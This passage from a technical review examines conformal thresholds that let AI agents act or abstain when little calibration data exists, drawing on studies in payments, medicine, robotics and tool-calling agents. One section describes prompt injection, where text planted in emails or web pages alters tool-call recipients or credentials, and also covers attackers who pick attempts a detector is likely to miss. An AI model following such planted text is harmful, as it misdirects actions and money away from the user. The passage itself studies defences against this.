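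√(2 ln(G/δ) / n_g),

where G is the number of groups and δ, here 5%, is the failure probability they share.

Xu and colleagues sorted 2,674 monthly series of demand for car parts by how often demand was zero, then divided them into equal groups.

| Number of groups | Series in each | Average improvement, lowest to highest group | Margin | Groups accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,337 | 0.093 to 0.116 | 0.074 | 2 of 2 |
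| 4 | 668–669 | −0.157 to 0.105 | 0.115 | 0 of 4 |
| 8 | 334–335 | −0.057 to 0.138 | 0.174 | 0 of 8 |

Going from two groups to four multiplies the margin by 1.54. Halving the group size contributes a factor of 1.41, and sharing δ among more groups contributes the remaining 1.09. With two groups, the mean absolute error on later data was 0.391. With four or eight, the rule never updated, so the error was 0.573, the same as leaving every value unchanged. A rule without a margin, which updated wherever the average improvement was positive, had errors of 0.446 with four groups and 0.420 with eight.

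Sample size is only part of the explanation, because Xu and colleagues fitted new forecasts for every division. Some of these forecasts were worse than making no update, and more data would not have made them pass. The best groups, however, did fail because of the margin. The best of the four groups improved by 0.105, which would have passed the two-group margin of 0.074, and the best of the eight would have passed the four-group margin. The researchers added this comparison after the main experiment, so it is an unplanned sensitivity check.

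Their simulation isolates the effect of sample size better because the groups and proposed updates stay the same throughout. The rule accepted beneficial groups 45% of the time with 50 cases per group, 67% with 200 and 89% with 1,000. With 200 cases per group, the rule accepted at least one harmful group in 7% of calibrations without a margin, but in only about one in a million with one.

This method certifies an average improvement over doing nothing, rather than coverage or the error rate of executed actions. Its margin ignores how much the improvements vary. In another dataset, a group of 1,540 series failed with this margin but would have passed with one based on the observed variance. The choice of statistical bound therefore partly determines how finely an operator can divide the data.

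### Group thresholds in a survey

Rafe and Das (2026) tested group thresholds for conformal prediction itself in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*. They used answers from 4,591 US adults in a Pew Research Center survey to predict, on a five-point scale, how positive or negative each person expected AI's impact to be. They divided the respondents by race and education into 12 groups, with 32 to 355 calibration cases each. They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data with a 10% budget and weighted the results to represent the US population. Their main measure was the gap in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered groups in each split.

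Rafe and Das's most accurate model was XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method. With it, group thresholds widened the average gap from 13.5 to 14.7 percentage points and enlarged the prediction sets from 3.24 to 3.28 answers out of five. They conclude that group-specific calibration does not reliably fix unfair coverage. They attribute the failure to small calibration groups and to the model being more overconfident in some groups than in others.

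Their results for individual groups look better. The table gives coverage averaged over the 100 splits.

| | One pooled threshold | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group average | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Highest group average | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Difference | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Average gap within a split | 13.5 points | 14.7 points |

Group thresholds removed much of the pooling bias, raising the lowest average coverage almost to the 90% target. Their guarantee applies to unweighted average coverage, so a weighted figure can fall slightly short. Coverage for Black graduates, the worst-covered group under the pooled threshold, rose from 86.7% to 92.5%.

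The gap within a single split also includes sampling error. The smallest group has only about 31 test respondents per split, so its measured coverage has a standard deviation of more than five points even with a perfect threshold. With 12 groups, chance alone would produce a gap of about ten points if every group's true coverage were exactly 90%. Group thresholds add more noise because each is based on few cases. That noise matters to anyone who calibrates only once, but the wider gap is not evidence that the worst-covered group was better off with the pooled threshold.

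Group thresholds also widened the gap when the groups were larger, from 5.0 to 5.6 points with four racial groups and from 2.7 to 3.2 with three education groups. The smallest education group has about 340 calibration cases, so tiny groups cannot be the whole explanation. But even with 340 cases, coverage has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is large next to a gap of 2.7. The result also depends on the model. With a baseline that gives every respondent the same prediction, group thresholds reduced the gap across the 12 groups from 13.8 to 10.9 points.

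Rafe and Das also tried a compromise that moves each group's threshold towards the pooled one. The group's own threshold gets a weight of n_g/(n_g + 50), which is 39% for the smallest group and 88% for the largest. With XGBoost, the gap was 13.3 points, nearly the same as with one pooled threshold, and the lowest group average was 89.5%.

Rafe and Das justify the weights with a formula that minimises mean squared error. With error measured in coverage, the constant of 50 is the best choice when a group's pooling bias is about four points. The observed group averages under the pooled threshold were all closer to 90% than that, so by the same formula more weight on the pooled threshold would have been better. But the compromise threshold keeps part of the pooling bias, and it is no longer a score at a known rank in the group. As they acknowledge, it therefore has no finite-sample guarantee.

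## First position: abstain when the action's own group is too small

The office agent has only eight labelled payments to new payees, too few to compute a usable threshold. The most cautious response is for the agent to stop making these payments itself. It can still prepare them, but a person must approve each one until the company has enough labelled cases.

The argument for refusing is that none of the company's other certificates covers this payment. Even the narrowest, the 5% certificate for all payments, allows an error rate of up to 37.5% on payments to new payees. If the agent relies on that certificate to pay a new payee, it assumes that new payees are like old ones. Eight cases are too few to test that assumption, and a forged invoice is likely to name a new account. A refusal means that nobody knows how often such payments are wrong, not that this one probably is.

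In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) tested rules that use an image of a skin lesion to choose one of four actions, from routine follow-up to urgent specialist care. They wanted to limit how often patients with melanoma or squamous-cell carcinoma, two serious cancers, were sent to routine follow-up. With the limit set at 5%, the selected rule passed for the two cancers together and for melanoma alone, which had 302 cases. It failed for squamous-cell carcinoma, which had 42 cases, even though it sent none of those patients to routine follow-up.

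A rule with a true error rate of 6.9% would make no errors in 42 cases one time in 20, so this record could not support a 5% budget even if this were the only test. Li and Yu ran four tests on each of 336 candidate rules. After correction for all 1,344 tests, the upper limit on the error rate for squamous-cell carcinoma is 21.6%. The combined certificate for the two cancers does not show this gap because seven in eight of its cases are melanoma.

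In robotics, kinds of action missing from the training data can do worse than the rest. In *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm picks up groceries, and a movement counts as a violation if it exceeds the item's force limit. The robot picks the best of several candidate movements, then uses a risk score to decide whether to run it. When the researchers trained the risk model on seven items and tested it on the other three, the median violation rate among executed movements was 5.2% for tomato sauce, 5.7% for milk and 9.4% for ketchup. All three medians exceed the 5% limit, although the researchers count it as met for two of the three items.

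### Making missing evidence block the action

Code that refuses such actions has to handle special cases in small groups, and these are easy to get backwards. For example, the infinite conformal threshold described earlier should block every payment, but it lets every payment through if the code treats it as an ordinary cutoff. The agent would then be unrestricted when the company has the least evidence, and it would become more cautious only when the group reached 19 labelled cases.

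Conformal risk control has a similar problem. It uses the largest threshold that meets the budget, and in a small group no threshold does. The safe value to return is then minus infinity, because no action is executed. The code returns this value if the search starts at minus infinity and raises the threshold only when a candidate meets the budget.

The formula printed in *BOKBO* has the direction wrong. It defines the threshold as the infimum, roughly the lowest value, of all thresholds that meet the budget. Read literally, this means the robot never moves when there is enough data for some threshold to meet the budget, because every stricter threshold also meets it and the infimum is minus infinity. When there is too little data for any threshold to meet the budget, the infimum is by convention plus infinity, and the robot executes everything. The experiments must have used a different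 rule, because the robot executed most movements at a 5% budget and typically none at 1%, where 75 calibration cases were too few.

Counting errors is no safer. A program that approves a group when its errors number at most α × n will approve a group with no cases, because 0 ≤ 0 is true. Li and Yu prevent this by defining the error rate of an empty group of severe cases as 100%, so it can never pass. An empty group also fails under an exact upper confidence limit, which is 100% when there is no data.

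*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) uses a different kind of certificate, which has its own empty case. It checks agents that act on stored memories, which may be out of date or forged. Before a risky action, the system lists possible states of the world. For example, if the agent wants to delete a temporary folder, the folder may still be temporary, or colleagues may now share it. The system scores how badly each state fits the evidence, and a conformal threshold removes the states that fit worst. An action receives a certificate if it is safe in every remaining state. If the true state remains with probability at least 1−α, the system takes an unsafe action with probability at most α.

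If the threshold removes every state, no remaining state makes the action unsafe, so by this definition every action receives a certificate. The guarantee still holds on average, because losing the true state is one of the misses that α allows, but an implementation should treat an empty list as a reason to block. An infinite threshold doesn't cause this problem in this system, because it keeps every listed state and the agent acts only if the action is safe in all of them.

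Prediction sets can also be empty, when no answer scores within its cutoff. In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) used prediction sets to classify people as having Parkinson's disease, having one of a group of atypical conditions, or being healthy. When a set is empty, their main method adds the most probable diagnosis. This can only raise coverage, so it does no harm in a list that a doctor reads. But an agent that acts whenever the set contains exactly one answer would act on cases where no answer scored within its cutoff.

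### What existing systems do below the minimum

*Learning What to Skip* follows the refusal rule most closely. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied workflows in which several language-model components plan a task, solve it twice, verify the answer and summarise it. The action needing permission is skipping a component to save computation. For each kind of skip, the method looks for a threshold at which no calibration task came out worse than with the full workflow and an upper confidence limit on the rate of worse results is at most 15%. If no threshold qualifies, the method excludes that skip and the component runs.

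This default is safe, but the standard of evidence is low. The upper limit is approximate, at 80% confidence, and five clean cases satisfy it. The exact binomial limit for five clean cases is 27.5%, and it takes ten clean cases to get below 15%. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the limit applies to each threshold separately and does not account for the search among thresholds. In the four calibrations they report in detail, each kind of skip had at least 50 cases, so they don't test the rule for small groups.

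*BOKBO* can give each task its own threshold, which requires 19 calibration cases per task at a 5% budget. Deployments with fewer cases per task use one threshold for all tasks instead of abstaining, so the robot keeps moving when a refusal rule would stop it.

When the evidence for a group is insufficient, Li and Yu's system makes no claim about that group but still recommends an action. For example, it recommends one of the four actions for a patient with squamous-cell carcinoma and marks the evidence for that group as insufficient. If no candidate rule passes the main tests, the system selects one that meets weaker criteria and labels its evidence as descriptive. At a 1% budget, the system did this on all three of their datasets, which covered chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal images.

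That arrangement suits a system that advises a doctor, who can read the label. Software that carries out its own recommendations also needs a rule that blocks any action without a certificate. Li and Yu's groups could not be used in such a rule, because nobody knows that a patient belongs to the squamous-cell group until the diagnosis is made. The office agent, however, can check whether a payee is new before it pays.

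Akewar and Ranjan's *SafeCommit* uses one threshold for all kinds of action, so it has no group whose size could trigger a refusal. It blocks an action only when the facts of the case are uncertain. Rare actions can still be a problem, because the system may fail to list the true state. If that happens with probability β, the bound on unsafe actions rises to α + β. Measuring β for a rare kind of action would take labelled cases of that kind, which are missing. Akewar and Ranjan recommend monitoring coverage separately by domain and by severity of action.

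### How often the system stops acting

The robot study shows the benefits and drawbacks of separate thresholds when groups are just large enough. With 375 calibration cases and ten tasks, each task has about 38 cases. The shared threshold is allowed to let through 17 violations, which could all be on the ketchup task. A task's own threshold is allowed to let through none, so it must lie below the lowest-scored violation for that task.

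Separate thresholds reduced median participation from 80% to 74%. The median violation rate among executed movements rose from 3.1% to 3.4%, but results improved for the worst tasks. The table gives the three hardest items. "Within budget" is the share of random data splits in which the violation rate among executed movements was at most 5%.

| Item | Within budget, shared threshold | Within budget, own threshold | Abstention | Violations among executed movements | Violations among all cases |
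|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketchup | 71% | 93% | 46% | 12.4% | 6.7% |
| Tomato sauce | 78% | 94% | 59% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Milk | 79% | 95% | 48% | 8.7% | 4.5% |

The last column is the joint rate, calculated from the two columns before it. For tomato sauce and milk, it is below 5% even though about one in ten executed movements was a violation. Singh and colleagues state their guarantee for the rate among executed movements, but their inequality, like CORA's, bounds only the joint rate.

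The paper does not make clear whether these abstention and violation rates are for the shared threshold or for separate ones. Elsewhere it gives median violation rates of only 4.3% to 6.1% for the same three items. All the results come from simulation.

In the Parkinson's study, the rare group was the 171 of 3,434 participants who had atypical conditions. Bi and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each diagnosis, with a coverage target of 95% for the atypical group and 90% for the other two. At 95%, the conformal formula requires at least 19 cases. Each calibration set had about 34 people from the atypical group, which is enough, but with so few the cutoff is the largest of their scores.

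When the model had to name one diagnosis, it identified only 10.3% of atypical cases. With that cutoff, the same model's prediction sets included the atypical diagnosis for 98.1% of these cases, and the average set contained 1.8 of the three diagnoses. A more cautious version combined the sets from 21 analyses, which used different models and assumptions about missing data. It included the atypical diagnosis for every atypical case, but also for 97.5% of all records.

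Under the cautious version, only 287 of 10,302 sets (2.8%) named a single diagnosis, so an agent that acted only on such sets would hardly ever act. A less cautious version named a single diagnosis in 28% of cases. When that diagnosis was the atypical one, it was wrong 60% of the time, even though coverage for atypical cases was 96.7%. This can happen because coverage within a diagnosis limits how often the method misses people who have it, but not how often the method is wrong when it names that diagnosis alone.

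### Urgent actions and the cost of review

The obvious objection to abstaining is that it blocks unusual actions, some of which may be urgent. For example, a company may have to pay a new supplier before it will deliver. In medicine, doing nothing can be dangerous. Li and Yu count "no action" as the harmful action for a patient with an abnormal chest X-ray, so a system that defaulted to it would cause the error it was supposed to prevent. The fallback therefore has to be safe for the severe cases.

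Such a fallback can carry a surprisingly small penalty. Li and Yu compared their method with a blanket rule that gives every patient the same safe action, using a penalty scale set by clinicians on which the worst mismatch between patient and action scores 10. The blanket rule's average penalty was lower on skin lesions (1.25 compared with 1.53) and retinal images (1.42 compared with 1.71), but much higher on chest X-rays (2.94 compared with 1.18). It made no severe errors on any of the three datasets, so on the first two their more elaborate method had no advantage. The penalties reflect clinicians' preferences among actions and don't include delays or limited capacity.

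Review also costs money, and the cost assigned to it determines how much review the system requests. In a further experiment with chest X-rays, Li and Yu added the option of referring the case to a person, which they assumed is never harmful. The table shows how the selected rule changed with the cost of a referral, on the same scale.

| Cost of a referral | Cases referred | Severe cases given a harmful action |
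|---|---|---|
| No referral option | – | 0.50% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 74% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0.18% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 0.36% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.14% |

When the penalty for referral is lowest, the system sends every case to a person. The referral rate doesn't fall steadily as the penalty rises, because the method minimises total loss on the calibration data and can switch to a quite different rule.

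The assumption that referral is never harmful is important. In CORA, harm rose above the target when a second model apparently released actions that the threshold had stopped. A tired accountant who approves every payment in the queue would have the same effect. Li and Yu say that their results do not measure clinicians' actual workload or patients' outcomes, and they propose a supervised study to measure delays and how often clinicians override the system.

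An agent can reduce the number of reviews by looking for more information before it abstains. *SafeCommit* does this with low-risk checks, such as reading a file's metadata, looking up a permission or doing a trial run. Without these checks, it failed to act in 52.8% of simulated episodes and took an unsafe action in 2.5% (5.3% of the episodes in which it acted). When allowed up to two checks per episode, it used 0.55 on average, always acted, and took an unsafe action in 2.6% of episodes.

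The simulation tested this approach under favourable conditions, because the true state was always on the list and each check gave a reliable answer. Akewar and Ranjan present it as a proof of concept. Checks also don't solve the problem that small groups pose. Looking up a supplier's registration may settle whether one invoice is genuine, but it doesn't show how often the agent is wrong about new payees.

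Abstaining from one action need not end the task. In *Learning What to Skip*, if the system is not allowed to skip the verifier, it runs the verifier and then considers skipping the summariser. On one set of 100 programming tasks, always skipping the verifier reduced the number of correct programs from 63 to 61. The selective method skipped the verifier on 57 tasks and the summariser on the other 43, and kept all 63 correct.

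The reported saving of 31.2% of tokens (the units of text a model processes) looks too high. Skipping the verifier wherever the safety check allowed it saved 12.9%, and skipping the summariser on all 100 tasks saved 17.0%. A method that skips only one component per task should not save more than their sum, 29.9%.

### Labels for actions the agent never takes

Abstaining can also keep the group too small. If the agent never pays a new payee, the company may never learn whether the agent would have paid correctly. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this problem for skipped components. Records of complete workflows show what happened when every component ran, but not what would have happened if one had been skipped. The same records could occur whether skipping is harmless or harmful, so no amount of such data is enough to determine which is true.

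They solved this by running each of 3,290 tasks six times, once in full and five times with a component left out, and comparing the results. This was possible because the tasks had known answers and a bad run harmed nobody, but a company can't make the same payment twice to see which version was right.

Many office actions can be labelled without being carried out. A reviewer can compare a proposed payment with the contract and the supplier's details, and label the proposal as right or wrong without sending any money. For these actions, labels go missing mainly when the system discards a blocked proposal, or when the reviewer makes the payment from scratch and nobody records what the agent had proposed. The problem is harder to solve when only the outcome reveals the error. Whether a robot's grip is too strong depends on the force it applies, so Singh and colleagues had to get their labels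 from a simulator.

Li and Yu recommend a shadow or silent-mode study before any clinical use, which would record what the system would have done while people continue to make the decisions. It would measure errors, evidence for each group and the expected number of referrals, but they have not run one.

Abstaining on all payments to new payees has a statistical advantage because every one of them then goes to a reviewer, whatever its score. The labels therefore cover the whole group, as calibration requires. Once the agent has a threshold and starts paying, reviewers see only the payments with high scores. The company must then also check a random sample of the payments the agent made, or its new labels will no longer represent the group.

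Targeted collection can also reduce the amount of labelling. Li and Yu calculate how many severe cases each dataset would need even if the rule made no errors. For chest X-rays at a 1% budget, they would need 1,233 severe cases, and they had 366. Testing one candidate rule instead of 2,394 would lower the requirement to 459, which is still more than they had.

The office agent is closer to its target. For a 5% budget under the average guarantee, it needs 19 labelled payments to new payees and is 11 short. If the company labelled actions at random, only 0.4% of them would be payments to new payees, so it would have to label about 2,750 more actions to find those 11. If reviewers instead label every payment to a new payee, they need only 11 labels. For 95% confidence that the threshold is within budget, the company needs 59 such payments, or 51 more, and the threshold must let through no errors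 among them. Under either guarantee, the company still has to wait until it has enough new payees to pay, even if reviewers label only those payments.

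## Second position: calibrate a sparse group together with related groups

The office agent has 60 labelled payments, enough to set a threshold at its 5% budget, but only eight of them went to new payees. If the company does not want to review every payment to a new payee, it can apply the threshold calibrated on all 60 payments. The certificate then covers payments in general, and the error rate on payments to new payees could be as high as 37.5%, as calculated earlier.

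A certificate on all payments can still be useful if a wrong payment costs the company about the same whoever receives it. The company then cares about the total number of wrong payments, which the certificate limits. If the agent proposes 60 payments a month, a 5% budget allows three wrong ones on average. The argument fails if mistakes in the rare group are much more expensive, for example because the company can't recover money paid on a forged invoice.

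Pooling also depends on a sensible hierarchy. Payments to old and new payees both involve an invoice, an amount and an account, so the scoring model may well make similar mistakes on them. It is less likely to make the same mistakes on calendar entries. The narrowest group with enough cases is therefore usually the best pool, although having enough cases doesn't guarantee that they are alike.

### Climbing the hierarchy

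A fallback based on counts can follow these steps:

1. Fix the tree of groups in advance. For each kind of action, also name the coarsest group whose threshold it may use, called its permitted root.
2. Count the labelled cases in the action's narrowest group and work out the group's certification floor.
3. If the floor is above the error budget, move up one level and repeat, but go no higher than the permitted root.
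4. Put all the cases that will share a threshold into one final group, and compute one threshold for that group.
5. Abstain if even the permitted root has too few cases, or if no threshold in the final group meets the budget.
6. With every executed action, record which group's certificate it relied on.

Under the average guarantee, the eight payments to new payees have a floor of 11.1%, which is above the 5% budget. The agent moves up to the group of all 60 payments and stops there because the floor of 1.6% is within the budget. The 60 payments share one threshold, which may let through two errors. The log should record "certified as a payment", not "certified as a payment to a new payee".

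The stronger guarantee makes the choice of permitted root important. After the fallback there are three final groups: 60 payments, 340 other external writes and 1,600 remaining actions. If they share a failure probability of 5%, each needs at least 80 cases, so 60 payments are too few. If payments are the permitted root, the agent abstains on all of them. If the company instead allows payments to use the threshold for external writes, the combined group has 400 cases, which is more than enough. But most of those cases are emails and forms, and a 5% certificate on external writes does not limit the error rate for new payees.

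The minimum count should come from the budget and the type of guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed minimum of 30 cases. Its budget is 10%, and its main test divides a 5% failure probability among five groups, so a group needs at least 44 cases without an error to get a threshold. A group of 35 would meet the minimum but never get a threshold, and it would take up a share of the failure probability that the other groups could have used.

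### Which cases belong in the pool

A fallback can go wrong even if the pool is large enough. Suppose the company gives the 52 payments to known payees their own threshold, and uses the threshold from all 60 payments only for new payees. The pooled certificate assumes that every payment uses the pooled threshold, but here only payments to new payees do. Errors on new payees could use up the whole pooled budget at a rate of 37.5%, while errors on known payees use up their own budget at a rate of 5%. The error rate for all payments would then be 9.3%, although both thresholds met their budgets.

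One way to avoid this is to use one threshold for all payments, but then payments to known payees would lose their separate threshold. Another is to pool only cases that have no threshold of their own. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026), which concerns systems that choose which data sources to consult, takes the second approach. Its method removes a group that keeps its own threshold from every coarser group. It also chooses the levels on one part of the calibration data and sets the thresholds on another. For the office agent, the removal rule would leave only the eight new-payee payments in the pool, so they would gain nothing from pooling.

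A compromise is to use known payees' own threshold only if it is stricter than the pooled one. A stricter threshold cannot raise the joint error rate, so the pooled certificate still holds for all payments.

The same mismatch appears in a different form in Salem and colleagues' study of language models that answer multiple-choice questions and abstain when unsure. Their method first tests each question against the threshold of its narrowest group. If the question fails, the method tests it against the threshold of the next broader group. The questions that reach a coarse group are harder than average because the model has already answered the easy ones at narrower levels. A threshold based on the whole coarse group would be too loose for them, so Salem and colleagues calibrate each group on the questions left unanswered in its subgroups.

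They tested this on 1,172 school science questions, using half for calibration in each of 500 random splits. The narrow groups were easy, medium and hard questions, classified by the model's confidence. The table compares the hierarchy with a single threshold for all questions, with the allowed error rate among answered questions set at 10%.

| Model | Questions answered, one threshold | Questions answered, hierarchy | Splits over budget, one threshold | Splits over budget, hierarchy |
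|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

For Qwen3-4B, calibrating on leftover questions accounts for about 26 of the 37 points of lost participation, and dividing the failure probability accounts for the rest. None of the groups was sparse, since each third had nearly 200 calibration questions. The experiment therefore shows how much a hierarchy with second chances can reduce participation, but it provides little evidence about how well pooling works for a rare group.

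Retesting a rejected action against a coarser group's threshold is hard to justify, because a payment that fails the payments threshold could still pass a looser threshold for external writes. In the protocol above, the agent moves to a coarser group only when a group has too few cases. If an action fails the threshold of a group with enough cases, the agent does not retest it.

### Pooling the arguments of a tool call

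Rahman and colleagues applied a count-based fallback to software agents in July 2026. Their agents make tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software. To send an email, for example, the agent fills in the call's arguments, or fields: a recipient, a body and perhaps an attachment. Text planted in an email or web page that the agent reads could change one of these fields.

The consequences depend on the argument, so Rahman and colleagues give each one a role. Target fields determine where an action goes (e.g. a recipient or bank account), and credential fields determine whose authority it uses. Command fields hold instructions to run, and content fields hold material such as an email body. Two further roles, selector and control, cover other arguments in one of the benchmarks. A field counts as violated if untrusted text changed its value against the user's intentions. For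 example, outside text may legitimately shape an email's body but should not determine its recipient.

The score compares a field's similarity to the untrusted text with its similarity to the user's own request. A high score suggests outside influence. If the score is above the threshold, the system restores a trusted value when it has one, and otherwise abstains or asks a person. The violation rate is a joint rate, the share of all fields in a role that are both violated and allowed through.

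The fallback rule uses the certification floor directly. For a role with n calibration fields and a budget of α, the role joins a pool of high-risk roles if

1/(n + 1) > α.

Otherwise it gets its own threshold. The only level above a single role is the pool of target, credential and command fields.

The study used recorded runs of six language models from 2024 and 2025 and randomly split the data into calibration and test sets 20 times. The table shows why the credentials group had to be calibrated on pooled data at a 1% budget.

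| Group | Calibration fields | Certification floor |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 145–531 per model | 0.2–0.7% |
| Credential | 0–22 per split | 6.7–63.6%, averaged over splits for each model |
| High-risk pool | about 200–700 per model, from the floors | 0.14–0.49% |

The 63.6% is for Qwen2.5-7B, which had no credential fields in some splits, so the floor in those splits was 100%. GPT-4o had the most credential fields, but its average floor was still 6.7%, far above the budget.

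### Why the pooled certificate does not cover credentials

The pool can support a 1% certificate for every model, but by the bound given earlier, a rare role's violation rate can be as high as 1% divided by its share of the pool. GPT-4o's pool has about 500 fields, of which 8 to 22 are credentials, depending on the split. A 1% certificate for the pool therefore allows a violation rate of 23% to 62% for credentials. Llama 3.3 70B has two to six credentials in a pool of about 370, so the certificate limits their violation rate to around 60% at best, and in some splits it sets no limit.

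Rahman and colleagues say they do not certify credentials individually. They observed no credential violations in any of the six models, but there were only about 91 credential fields across all six. With no violations among 91 independent fields, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 299 independent fields with no violations. Combining the models is another form of pooling, because it assumes that their credentials are equally easy to protect.

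The pool also has the overlap problem described above. Its size implies that it includes the target fields, although these keep their own threshold when the system runs. The pooled certificate still holds if the target threshold is at least as strict as the pooled one, but the published algorithm doesn't require this.

### One guarantee for all final groups

The basic thresholds meet their budgets on average. Rahman and colleagues also give a simultaneous certificate that keeps all the final groups within budget with probability at least 1−δ. They divide δ equally among the groups. For each threshold in a group, they count the calibration fields that are both violated and allowed, and compute an exact binomial upper limit on the violation rate. They then choose the loosest threshold whose limit is within budget.

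This procedure needs no correction for searching over many thresholds. The true violation rate can only rise as the threshold gets looser, so any unsafe threshold lies at or beyond the point where the rate first exceeds the budget. If the procedure chooses an unsafe threshold, the upper limit at that point must also have been within budget, because a stricter threshold lets through no more violations. Apart from a technical detail about ties, the binomial limit was then too low at one fixed threshold, which happens with probability at most the group's share of δ. A union bound extends the guarantee to all the groups.

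Salem and colleagues can't use this argument, because they limit the error rate among answered questions, which can fall as the threshold gets looser. They test 100 thresholds and take the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the search. That may partly explain why the single threshold exceeded the error limit in 9% to 11% of their splits when δ was 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set. Chance variation in the test half could also have pushed some splits over the limit.

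The certificate for tool calls also assumes that fields within a group are independent. An email with several recipients contributes several target fields, and Rahman and colleagues count all of them. If this is common, they suggest keeping one field per role from each run.

### What separate thresholds achieved

The two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test whether planted text can mislead an agent. AgentDojo covers banking, office work, messaging and travel. There, an ordinary conformal threshold for whole actions, with a 10% budget, let through violations in 10.5% of GPT-4o's target fields. Separate role thresholds with a 1% budget let through none. On InjecAgent with GPT-4o-mini, the whole-action method had an overall violation rate of 2.9%, within its 10% budget, but it allowed every attacked target field. The role thresholds again allowed none.

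These comparisons are uneven because the budgets differ. In a fairer test, Rahman and colleagues tuned four single-threshold methods to a 1% budget for target fields. Some of these gave extra weight to rare or risky fields. Each exceeded the budget on at least one model, with violation rates of up to 21.2%, while role thresholds kept the rate between 0.0% and 0.3%. This test used a diagnostic score that reads the attacker's text, which a real system would not have.

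The next table averages over the six models and uses a score that a real system could compute. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which any high-risk field was compromised. The fixed threshold and the rule that blocks whole actions are simplified versions of published defences.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, abstaining | Tasks completed, restoring trusted values | Legitimate fields blocked or changed |
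|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Block whole actions | 1.0% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| One fixed threshold | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| One conformal threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Conformal threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

If the system abstains whenever it flags a field, it completes only 9.9% of tasks with role thresholds, compared with 27.2% with the fixed threshold, but attack success falls from 2.1% to zero. Restoring trusted values recovers much of the lost task completion, because a single suspicious recipient no longer stops the whole action.

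This drawback may be partly avoidable. At a 2% budget, five of the six models had a target violation rate of 0.0%, so the thresholds were stricter than necessary. If violations are common and no scores are tied, Aldirawi and Guo's lower bound implies a rate of at least 0.6%, even with only 145 fields. Tied scores are a possible explanation, because if many violated fields have the same score, the threshold must either block them all or let them all through.

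The researchers got all these results by applying different thresholds to tool calls saved from earlier runs, without running the agents again. In live use, an agent might respond to a blocked call by asking the user or trying another approach, so the completion rates are estimates.

The violation rates also depend on how common attacks are. In the benchmarks, between 85% and 94% of the target fields were attacked. If only 1% of recipients in an ordinary office were attacked, a 1% budget would hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues therefore offer a version that calibrates only on attacked fields. It limits the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks are, but it needs enough attacked fields in each role.

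### How the role thresholds held up under change

Rahman and colleagues then tested the target thresholds under eight new conditions, with different models and kinds of attack. They separated the effect of having a threshold for each role from the effect of using conformal calibration to set it. The violation budget was 2%. Compliance is the share of conditions in which the observed violation rate stayed within this budget, averaged over 20 repetitions.

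| Thresholds | Compliance | Worst violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, one fixed threshold | 65.6% | 2.9% |
| Old data, one conformal threshold | 57.5% | 5.2% |
| Old data, fixed threshold per role | 100% | 0.0% |
| Old data, conformal threshold per role | 100% | 0.0% |
| New data, fixed threshold per role | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| New data, conformal threshold per role | 97.5% | 0.8% |

With the old thresholds, separating the roles accounted for all of the improvement, and conformal calibration added nothing. Calibration helped only when the researchers reset the thresholds with labelled data from the new conditions. Compliance was then slightly lower than with the old thresholds, presumably because the new ones were less strict. But the new thresholds come with a new certificate, while the old ones carry no guarantee under changed conditions, however well they have performed.

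Conformal calibration mattered more when the tools were new. The researchers calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four areas and tested on the fourth. Across 24 combinations of model and area, conformal role thresholds always stayed within the 2% budget, with a worst violation rate of 1.5%. Fixed role thresholds stayed within it in 19 combinations, a single fixed threshold in 14 and a single conformal threshold in 12. The conformal role thresholds again blocked or changed many legitimate fields, 42.2% in this test.

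The method also worked when attackers chose the attempts that the detector was least likely to flag. The violation rate for target fields was 3.6% to 6.5% with a single fixed threshold, above the 2% budget, and zero with role thresholds. In another test, the detector lost most of the clues it relied on. After recalibration, the violation rate stayed below 0.1%, but because calibration can make up for a poor score only by blocking more, the system blocked or changed up to 84% of legitimate fields.

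These tests concern target fields, which have plenty of calibration data. They support separate thresholds for groups that are large enough, but they don't show that a pooled threshold protects a rare role when conditions change.

### Rare diagnoses grouped by body system

A medical study, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes* (Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues, January 2026), comes closer to testing the fallback on rare groups. Its method, Dynamically Grouped Conformal Prediction, uses the notes written when a patient is admitted to hospital to produce a set of possible main diagnoses. Each diagnosis has its own threshold, so the method doesn't need to know the true diagnosis in advance.

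The algorithm goes through the diagnoses one by one:

1. Count the calibration patients with the diagnosis.
2. If there are at least m, compute the conformal threshold from these patients alone.
3. If there are fewer, find the broader group to which the diagnosis belongs, compute a threshold from all patients in that group, and use it for the rare diagnosis.

The paper's example uses ICD-10, the international system of diagnosis codes, which is a tree. There, m is 10 and rheumatic chorea has only three patients. The method pools it with two related heart conditions, which have 17 and 12 patients, and computes its threshold from all 32. The two heart conditions keep their own thresholds.

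This is the overlap problem again. At 90% coverage, the threshold for the 32 patients could miss every case of rheumatic chorea, because they are less than 10% of the pool. If the two common conditions use their own thresholds, with average coverage of about 94% and 92%, coverage for the three conditions together would then be about 85%. The guarantee for the group holds only if every diagnosis in it uses the group's threshold.

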